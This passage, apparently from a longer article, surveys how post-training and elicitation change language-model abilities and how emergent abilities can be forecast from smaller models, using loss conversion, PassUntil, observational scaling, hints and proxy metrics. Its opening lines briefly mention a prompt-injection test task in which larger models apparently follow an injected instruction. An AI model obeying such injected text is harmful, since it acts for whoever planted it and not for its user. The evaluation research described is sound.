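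A reassuring trend in small models can therefore mean either that they resist a harmful behaviour or that they lack an ability it requires. The small models in the Prompt Injection task didn't list the dwarves, but they probably couldn't have done so even if a user had asked them directly. A developer can check this by giving the model the same instruction directly. If it can't carry the instruction out, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a larger model will behave.

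## How work after pretraining changes abilities at a fixed loss

A scaling law predicts a model's loss at the end of pretraining. Before release, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, train it with reinforcement learning, let it write out its reasoning before it answers, and connect it to tools such as a code interpreter. The loss prediction doesn't account for these changes, so two products built from the same pretrained model can have very different abilities even though they share its pretraining loss.

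The fixed loss describes only the pretrained model. Fine-tuning changes the parameters and can make a model worse at predicting ordinary web text while improving its scores on the task it is learning.

### Less training compute and higher scores

Each new GPT model up to GPT-4.5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ pretraining operations. But the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are counted, and it expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than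 GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 by most measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into an index that gives each model a single number. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 2.65. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year, so the gap equals about a year of progress. By the index's formula, if GPT-4.5 gets 50 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, GPT-5 would get about 64 per cent.

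So ranking the two models by training compute would have given the wrong order. GPT-5 didn't necessarily have a higher pretraining loss, though, since better data or a better architecture could have lowered its loss for the same compute.

The extra training can take much less compute than pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. Developers have since used much more. OpenAI, for example, increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

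### Prompts, repeated attempts and tools

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or light further training to get a trained model to show an ability it already has. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the elicitation method.

Prompting a model to reason step by step changes neither its parameters nor its pretraining loss, yet it made PaLM models of every size nearly perfect on the Modus Tollens task. On mathematical word problems it helped only very large models, so tests on small models would have given researchers no reason to try it on large ones. Developers now train reasoning models to write these steps without being prompted.

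Changing the prompt can also raise a model's score without changing its parameters. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested Marin's Delphi models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. With an ordinary prompt, models trained with less than about 10²² operations scored near zero. When the prompt included a worked solution with half the words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 per cent. Because the prompt gives away some of the answer, this isn't elicitation in the strict sense.

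Another method is to ask a model the same question many times and measure pass@N, the share of problems it solves at least once in N attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured pass@N for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on a task called BoxNet. Before any reinforcement learning, the model solved 3.8 per cent of the problems on a single attempt and 34.0 per cent within 1,024 attempts. If it had a 3.8 per cent chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. Its successes must therefore come from a minority of the problems, and on most of the rest its chance is tiny or zero.

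Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can identify the right answer, and a tool can sometimes do that. The model in the section on scoring wrote a working 50-line program on 8 per cent of attempts. If it can test each program reliably and try again, and its attempts are independent, it will have a working program within ten attempts 55 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller. Other tools replace a skill altogether. A model with a calculator needs to copy the numbers correctly but doesn't need to add them, so the size at which GPT-3 learned addition no longer matters.

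### How far models with the same pretraining diverge

Public leaderboards contain thousands of models fine-tuned from a much smaller number of pretrained ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to estimate the score a developer can expect after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute.

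Models fine-tuned from the same base can get very different scores. One fine-tuned version of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 48 per cent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, while the next best model built on that base scored 8 per cent. The top model's name includes "Benchmaxx", and Zhang and colleagues suggest that isolated results like this may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked questions, though they didn't investigate.

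Because of such outliers, they estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute instead of using the best score. The 98th percentile is the score that 98 per cent of models with that much compute don't exceed. Their fitting rule adds a penalty of 0.98 for each point by which a model's score is above the curve and 0.02 for each point by which it is below. Suppose 100 models have the same compute, with two above the curve and 98 below. Raising the curve by a small amount reduces the penalty by 2 × 0.98 times that amount and adds 98 × 0.02 times that amount. These are equal, so the curve stays where it is. The curve is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of pretraining compute.

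To test whether the curve holds for later models, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, across four periods up to March 2025.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | In later periods |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | shifted somewhat |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed difficult tasks) | 70.0% | held |
| MATH, level 5 | 53.9% | kept rising |
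| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | held |
| MuSR (reasoning over several steps) | 53.5% | held |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 56.3% | held |

"Held" means that the share of newer models below the old curve was within 2 points of 98 per cent. This test is one-sided, because a curve drawn far too high would have all the newer models below it and still be off by only 2 points. The result is good evidence that newer models didn't outperform the old curve on these four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also found that a second error measure, which lightly penalises a curve for being too high, was stable. Compute improved the predictions less than one might expect. The S-shaped curve missed its target by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Since the team compared periods only where their compute overlapped, the test doesn't show that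 the curve can be extended to larger compute budgets.

Post-training made the most difference on IFEval and MATH. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, pretrained models were already close to the boundary. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest models. The newer models may also have had better or longer pretraining, so the whole rise can't be attributed to post-training. Still, an early forecast of a newer model's MATH score based only on its size would have been about 90 points too low.

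### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Developers usually assume that a pretrained model with a lower loss will be better after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found an exception. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3 per cent worse on a test of following instructions and about 2 per cent worse on some standard benchmarks, which put it level with a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion.

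In experiments on small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, adding random noise of a fixed size to the finished parameters damaged predictions more the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning with fixed settings also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so training on more tokens lowers the loss measured after fine-tuning. Later, the fragility grows faster and that loss rises. Gentler fine-tuning delays this point but also limits how much the model can learn.

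The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate kept falling, so the later checkpoints differed in more than the number of training tokens. The controlled runs with small models removed that difference, and the effect remained.

OLMo-1B began to show the problem at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, more than 100 times the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, which nobody has established, the larger model might not decline until it had seen about 17 trillion tokens. The question is practical because Meta trained Llama-3-8B on close to that amount, 15 trillion tokens.

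Loss can also mislead a developer who is choosing between training settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained with different strengths of weight decay. The version with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks than versions with losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064. Under the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for compute, the difference between the lowest and highest of these losses is equivalent to a doubling of compute. A developer who relied on loss would therefore have rejected the 2.7064 version as wasting half the compute. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that developers still typically use pretraining loss to choose learning rates, token budgets and optimizers. It proposes training that favours parameters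 whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

Despite these exceptions, pretraining loss ranks models well when they share a training recipe and none was trained for an extremely long time. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score on the puzzles. They saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text, but they stopped its pretraining at 200 billion tokens, or about 200 per parameter, far fewer than OLMo-1B had seen when its problems appeared.

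### Whether reinforcement learning teaches or elicits

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. When Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model on mathematics problems alone, its score on BoxNet rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with a single attempt and from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent with 1,024 attempts. More often, though, the score rose with one attempt and fell with 1,024, especially in mathematics.

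An invented pair of problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 100% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has strengthened the method that solves problem A and eliminated a rare method that solved problem B. A benchmark that allows one attempt would show a large gain in ability.

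Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever gives a model new abilities. Shen and colleagues describe one 2025 paper in which pretrained models matched or beat their trained versions when given enough attempts, and another in which training combined old skills into new ones. In chess, where they could check each move, Shen and colleagues found evidence for both views. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

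Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in 3,840 answers from the trained Qwen model with those in 16 answers to each question from the original model. In 12.7 per cent of cases, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16. The original model may already have been able to use these strategies, because a strategy it uses in 4 per cent of its answers would be missing from a set of 16 about half the time. Their theory doesn't require new strategies, since a model can solve more or fewer problems just by changing how often it uses its existing ones.

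The distinction gets harder to detect by testing the original model as a strategy gets rarer. If the model used a strategy once in 10,000 attempts, even 1,024 attempts at a problem would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues set out to give reinforcement learning the kind of forecast that pretraining has. They measured the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the training set. Since a pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, they used an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

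R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely matched the rest of the run, up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours was used to forecast the pass rate out to 45,000.

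The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, while three runs of a single recipe differed by about 0.02. A recipe that leads at small budgets can also fall behind at larger ones. Each new recipe therefore needs its own fit, and the published forecasts mostly use the early part of a run to predict the later part. This is easier than predicting a large model's results from small models, as pretraining laws are used to do.

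Other researchers use a simpler rule: each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Meta reported this kind of gain in training scores for its model Muse Spark. The two rules give similar predictions over a short range, then diverge. In this invented example, a model starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60, and the straight line for the simpler rule passes through the first two points.

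| Compute | S-shaped curve | Equal gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 47% | 47% |
| 40 | 52% | 53% |
| 80 | 56% | 60% |
| 160 | 58% | 67% |

The two forecasts differ by one point at one doubling past the fitted range and by 9 points at three doublings, where one exceeds the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues saw this problem in real runs when they fitted both rules to 200 steps of training and continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both rules fitted the early data almost perfectly, but after step 200 the model trained on mathematics kept closer to equal gains, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Shen and colleagues, whose runs were also too short to reveal a ceiling, used the equal-gain rule and found that the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning grew with the logarithm of the pretraining tokens.

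These curves best forecast the average pass rate on problems like those in training. As with loss, the average can change smoothly while results on single problems do not. Shen and colleagues cite work in which models mastered some problems suddenly and failed others outright. Performance on other kinds of task is harder to predict. In Khatri's experiments, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-back problems was still rising. Cheng's forecasts were reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute but unreliable for coding and planning. When the team trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

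## Forecasting a named ability from smaller or weaker models

A developer can forecast a planned model's score on a particular test by giving the test to smaller models, fitting a curve to their scores and extending it. This works best on tasks where the smaller models already score well above chance. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on one such task from models trained with a thousandth of its computation, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Even then, the trend may not hold. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably.

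When every small model scores near zero, a few lucky answers determine the forecast. Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 problems each, and the second model is ten times the size of the first. The developer converts both scores to log odds, draws a straight line through them, and extends it to a model 100 times the size of the second. This is equivalent to fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores.

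| Correct, first model | Correct, second model | Forecast for the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 6 | 18% |

van Adrichem and colleagues saw the same problem in real models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to two small Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and the curve put the 32-billion-parameter model close to 100 per cent. That model scored 12.

Researchers have therefore looked for quantities that keep improving while the score stays flat.

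### Converting a loss into a score

One such quantity is the loss on the tokens of the right answer. A developer can forecast it from small models and convert it into an exact-match score with the formula from the section on scoring, accuracy = e^(−L × loss), where L is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponential magnifies any error in the forecast loss.

If the forecast loss on a 100-token answer is 0.02 per token, the total loss is 2 and the forecast accuracy is e^−2, or 13.5 per cent. Accuracy would be 9.1 per cent if the true loss were 20 per cent higher (a total of 2.4) and 20.2 per cent if it were 20 per cent lower (a total of 1.6).

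| Length of answer | Loss 20% higher | Loss as forecast (0.02) | Loss 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 78.7% | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| 100 tokens | 9.1% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| 500 tokens | 0.0006% | 0.0045% | 0.034% |

An error changes the forecast more when the total loss is large. A model that already gets most answers right has a small total loss, so the error changes its forecast only a little. For a model that nearly always fails, the same error can change the forecast severalfold.

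The error looks milder when expressed as model size. In the invented family of models in the section on scoring, the loss per token halved with every tenfold increase in size, so a 20 per cent error in the loss corresponds to a model about half or twice as large. A forecaster could misjudge one model's score and still be roughly right about the size at which the ability appears.

*Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws for average loss to very small models, with 4 to 34 million parameters, and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. The researchers could see no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Smaller models were much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

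Even the well-tuned laws, when fitted to separate samples of runs, agreed near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the loss floor differed widely. A small error in the floor greatly changes the predicted accuracy on long answers. If the loss on a task's tokens levelled off at 0.005 instead of zero, accuracy on 100-token answers could never exceed 61 per cent.

*Small-Scale Experiments* argues that a developer who only wants to improve a model's design doesn't need to forecast particular abilities. It relies on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have matching abilities at the same loss, even when their architectures differ. This held on the few easy benchmarks the researchers checked. But benchmark averages can match even when narrow abilities differ from seed to seed. Abilities also stop matching when the training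 data changes, and better data is one of the main things developers want to test.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for another reason, which Schaeffer and colleagues examined in their 2024 paper on why particular abilities remain hard to predict. The score depends on which option the model ranks first, so even an accurate forecast of the correct option's probability is not enough. The strongest wrong option's probability also changes as models grow, and it has to be forecast too.

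Suppose a model passes a four-option question if it gives the right option the highest probability, and a forecaster correctly predicts that this probability will rise from 0.35 to 0.40. The smaller model divides the remaining 0.65 evenly among the wrong options, so it passes. The larger model gives 0.45 to one wrong option and fails. A model is certain to fail below 0.25 and certain to pass above 0.5, but between those values the result depends on how it divides the rest. A model that can't tell the options apart gives the right one about 0.25, so it has to improve through this whole range before that probability alone guarantees a pass. Loss is easier to forecast partly because it depends only on the probability of the right token.

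### Counting rare successes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) forecasts the score itself, measuring it finely enough to detect changes in models that seem to fail completely. Its method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, or has made 100,000 attempts. If the second success comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 2 in 40,000, or 0.005 per cent.

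They then derived a law for the success rate. If the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, the exact-match formula becomes

success rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

where c and α are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α × ln N

In an invented example, one model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model ten times its size succeeds once in 1,000. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate is 11.5 for the smaller model and 6.9 for the larger, a ratio of 0.6. If that ratio holds for two more tenfold increases in size, the value falls to 4.1 and then 2.5, corresponding to success rates of 1.6 and 8.3 per cent. Both of the original models would probably have scored zero on a test of 100 problems.

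Hu's team trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the smaller models to forecast the largest one's scores on HumanEval and on two BIG-bench tasks, reasoning about dates and naming films from emoji. They tried fitting one curve to a whole test and a separate curve to each problem, since models improve on easy problems at smaller sizes than on hard ones. For problems on which small models had too few successes, they used the loss on the correct answer instead.

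| | HumanEval, code series | HumanEval, mixed series | Dates, mixed series | Emoji films, mixed series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 5.99% | 4.28% | 0.346% | 0.261% |
| Forecast, one curve per test | 6.55% | 5.19% | 0.377% | 0.238% |
| Forecast, one curve per problem | 5.99% | 4.40% | 0.352% | 0.311% |

The abstract reports the best of these results, a deviation of 0.05 per cent on HumanEval. The other three forecasts with one curve per problem missed by 2.9, 1.7 and 19 per cent of the actual score, and the simpler method was more accurate on the emoji task. These are still good forecasts, but they extrapolate only a short way in model size. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one and, because the training data grew in proportion, used about 2.6 times the computation.

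The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time and small improvements are hard to distinguish from random variation. It also takes a lot of compute, since it may need tens of thousands of attempts at each hard problem.

The law failed on five of eight BIG-bench tasks that test whether a model can follow unusual patterns in its prompt. On those five, improvement sped up as the models grew, so the line bent. Hu and colleagues called this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models didn't succeed once in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the line.

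Their explanation is that a network may contain several methods for the same task, each improving at its own rate, and the best one at any given size determines the score. The figures below are invented.

| Model size | Success rate of method A | Success rate of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.012% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.030% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 0.068% | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 8.2% |

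Each method follows the law exactly. A forecaster with models up to size 100 would be measuring method A and would predict 0.14 per cent for the largest model, but the true figure is nearly 60 times as high.

Researchers often say that abilities appear suddenly because the tasks have many steps, but Hu's team proved that this can't explain the acceleration. If success on each step follows the law, success on the whole chain improves more and more slowly relative to the law, because the hardest step increasingly determines the result. The team tested the alternative explanation, that a model has several methods for solving a task, only by fitting it to existing curves, and called this check superficial.

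### Inferring one score from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) based their forecasts on existing public models instead of training new ones. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarize most of their scores. Ruan's team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. One combination, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Adding two more, one that emphasized mathematics and code and one that mainly reflected programming, raised the total to about 97 per cent.

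Each model then has three values, S₁, S₂ and S₃. For a new task, the researchers fitted weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ and a constant α so that

log odds of success = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

This gives an S-shaped curve, which was fitted to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B, about 8.4 × 10²² operations, and tested on 30 that used more.

They tried the method on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. So many of the 47 models were already nearly perfect on the arithmetic tasks that the forecast would have been trivial, so they lowered the limit on computation to a quarter of its previous value and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks. Scores on all four tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the forecasts for stronger models were much more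 accurate than forecasts based on training computation. They published the fitted curves in May 2024, and the curves still fitted well that September when checked against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

Combining benchmarks helps because easy ones separate only weak models from each other, and hard ones separate only strong models. The combined measure rises smoothly over at least five orders of magnitude of computation, although most of the separate benchmarks are flat over part of that range. Training computation is a poorer guide than the combined measure because some model families gain more ability from the same amount of it.

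Ruan and colleagues forecast how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent, using a curve fitted to weaker models. Their forecast was close, but it used GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks as input, which a developer can't get for a model that doesn't exist yet. In July 2024 the team clarified that its predictions start from benchmark scores, not from training computation.

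To forecast an untrained model, a developer would first have to forecast the three values. This is possible because, within a family, the general value rises almost linearly with the logarithm of computation. But it adds another source of error, and most families contain only three to five sizes. For now the method is better suited to saving developers from running an expensive test on a model they already have.

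The forecast also depends on the new task drawing on the same abilities as the benchmarks. The 97 per cent figure describes variation among the benchmarks Ruan's team chose, so it is not evidence about an ability unlike any of them. The team also did not correct for benchmark questions that may have leaked into training data.

### Making the task easier for small models

A small model that fails a task from a prompt may manage it after fine-tuning on examples. Snell and colleagues used this to forecast the pretraining loss at which larger models would manage the task without fine-tuning. They described a model's score with a bent line:

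score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, and B is the score at chance level. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is the steepness of the rise.

They fine-tuned checkpoints of an open model, OpenLLaMA, with 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of data from each task. The more examples a checkpoint saw, the weaker it could be and still beat chance, so E moved to higher losses. They fitted this shift with the formula

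E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. Then they extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result was a forecast of the loss at which a model would gain the ability from prompting alone.

The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). With prompting alone, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or very near chance on all of them, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions eventually did better. On each task, the forecast of E was within 0.1 of the value the larger models later showed.

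A margin of 0.1 is wide, because lowering the loss from 2.11 to 2.01 on the invented loss curve in the first section takes nearly six times as much computation. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, though.

Snell's team also removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the method worked. On MMLU it succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model with the ability. The figures were 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. One GSM8K forecast failed even though forecasts from weaker and stronger checkpoints succeeded. The team attributed the failure to noise.

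The team then tried a harder case. The three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 per cent of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. The team forecast that a Llama 2 model would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast.

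The method needs small models that fine-tuning can raise above chance with enough examples, because otherwise there would be no shift to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that larger models would go through anyway or brings out something already present. They expect the method to work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints to forecast the accuracy of larger models. Showing small Delphi models half-hidden solutions lifted their GSM8K scores above zero without changing the models. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and a given amount of help had roughly the same effect as a fixed increase in model size at every level of accuracy. The researchers therefore fitted one S-shaped surface to accuracy across model size and amount of help, then used it to predict the accuracy of a large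 model with no help.

They tested three kinds of help. Masking hides some of the words in a worked solution, and truncation shows only its first part. In logit mixing, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the small model writes. A model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9 per cent on GSM8K. With logit mixing, a scaling law fitted to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted that score to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

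The other two methods don't need a stronger model. The team averaged their forecasts and compared them with ordinary scaling laws in 19 cases, using GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The average predicted the largest model's performance more accurately in 17 cases. Across everything the team tested, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary scaling laws.

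The average did well partly because its two component forecasts erred in opposite directions. When the team forecast Delphi's performance across a more than tenfold increase in computation, one was far too high and the other far too low. On a new task, the errors might not cancel. Help is also useful only to models that can follow it. Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12 per cent even when truncation left the whole solution visible.

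Chance differences between runs also matter. Logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points on Delphi with several seeds for most budgets, but 10.2 points with only the original seed at each budget. A developer would therefore have to train each small model several times with different seeds.

### Scoring a model on expert solutions

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models complete solutions and recorded how closely their probabilities matched the text at each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the key steps, given the steps before them. The measurement takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

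The 80 "proxy metrics" came from ten statistics, each averaged in eight ways. The statistics included whether the expert's token was the model's first choice, how high it ranked, and how widely the model spread its probability. Some of the averages gave more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model was uncertain. The experts were three strong open models, and their mistaken solutions were kept to make the test realistic.

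The main experiment used 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The team chose or combined metrics using four of the benchmarks and 60 per cent of the models, then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks.

| Basis for ranking | Average rank correlation with actual scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
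| One proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Three proxy metrics | 0.78 |
| All 80, with learned weights | 0.81 |

In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues used metrics measured on tiny models to predict how 25 collections of training text would rank by the performance of a billion-parameter model trained on each. The metrics ranked the collections as well as direct tests of small models did and took about 10,000 times less computation.

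Rankings don't show whether the best model will solve 5 or 50 per cent of the problems. To predict that, the team extrapolated the metrics, which followed smooth power laws during training, and converted them to accuracy. Over an 18-fold increase in computation, these forecasts had roughly half the error of those based on loss or computation.

Choosing the right metric for a new task is the hard part. Even when the team used the scores on all six benchmarks to pick the best single metric, that metric's average correlation was only 0.62. The learned weights worked on held-out benchmarks, but those also tested hard reasoning, like the benchmarks used to learn the weights. Simpler measures can fail when every model is weak. When van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models with nearly identical scores by their loss on the worked solutions, the ranking agreed weakly with the true one on AIME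 and no better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam.

Berti and colleagues describe a related 2024 approach in which Zhang and colleagues used simpler tasks as proxies for a harder task that models would master later. Zhang's team found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable.

### An alarm within one training run

Developers can also forecast when an ability will appear in a run that has already started. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried this with induction heads. These rely on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, and Howe used the formation of that head as a warning sign.

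Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The models learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when the previous-token head's score passed a fixed threshold, a median of 975 steps before the model gained the ability. Runs with earlier alarms also tended to gain the ability earlier (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss predicted this order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, because the loss changed when the ability was already emerging.

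Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within it in all 15 of the others. With the rule fixed in advance, the ability appeared within the window in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetitive text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The windows were narrow, but the step at which the ability appeared already varied little between runs. Someone who ignored the alarm and always guessed step 6,525, the middle of the range, would have been wrong by at most 875 steps, or about 15 per cent of the true figure.

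To test for false alarms, Howe trained networks that couldn't gain the ability, either because the text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs that could never learn to copy. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required some early sign of copying behaviour at the same time.

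The gap didn't stay fixed at 975 steps either. Halving the learning rate or the batch size, the amount of text in each training step, made the gap about 2.3 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the ability usually appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. This rule then held in all five runs at a new learning rate.

The preprint deserves attention for its method but little weight as evidence about large models. Howe is the only author and ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions beforehand, but in Howe's own public repository rather than with a third party, and nobody else seems to have repeated the work. The preprint does list the predictions that failed, including four whose failure Howe had specified in advance as a reason to abandon a claim. Its title is broader than its results, which concern one well-understood ability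 in very small networks. The corrected alarm gave no false alarms in 33 runs that couldn't gain the ability, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 per cent.

Howe acknowledges most of these limits. Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. A frontier laboratory also has only one large run, with no matching runs in which the ability is blocked. The alarm also comes late, about 84 per cent of the way to the ability. The order of events does hold outside artificial languages. In five public Pythia models, the previous-token head had formed by about 1 billion tokens, one checkpoint before the ability to copy appeared at about 2.1 billion. Howe found the same order in two OLMo models. But all five Pythia models gained the ability at the same checkpoint, so they can't be used to test whether the alarm predicts differences in timing between runs.

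### What a forecaster must already have

Every method here starts with an ability that someone has named and can test. Snell's team needed examples of the task for training, and Hu's needed a reliable way to mark many thousands of answers automatically. Hints and proxy metrics require written solutions, so a person or a stronger model must already be able to do the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect benchmarks with written solutions to become harder to build, because models will soon do well on most problems for which people can write clear, verified solutions.

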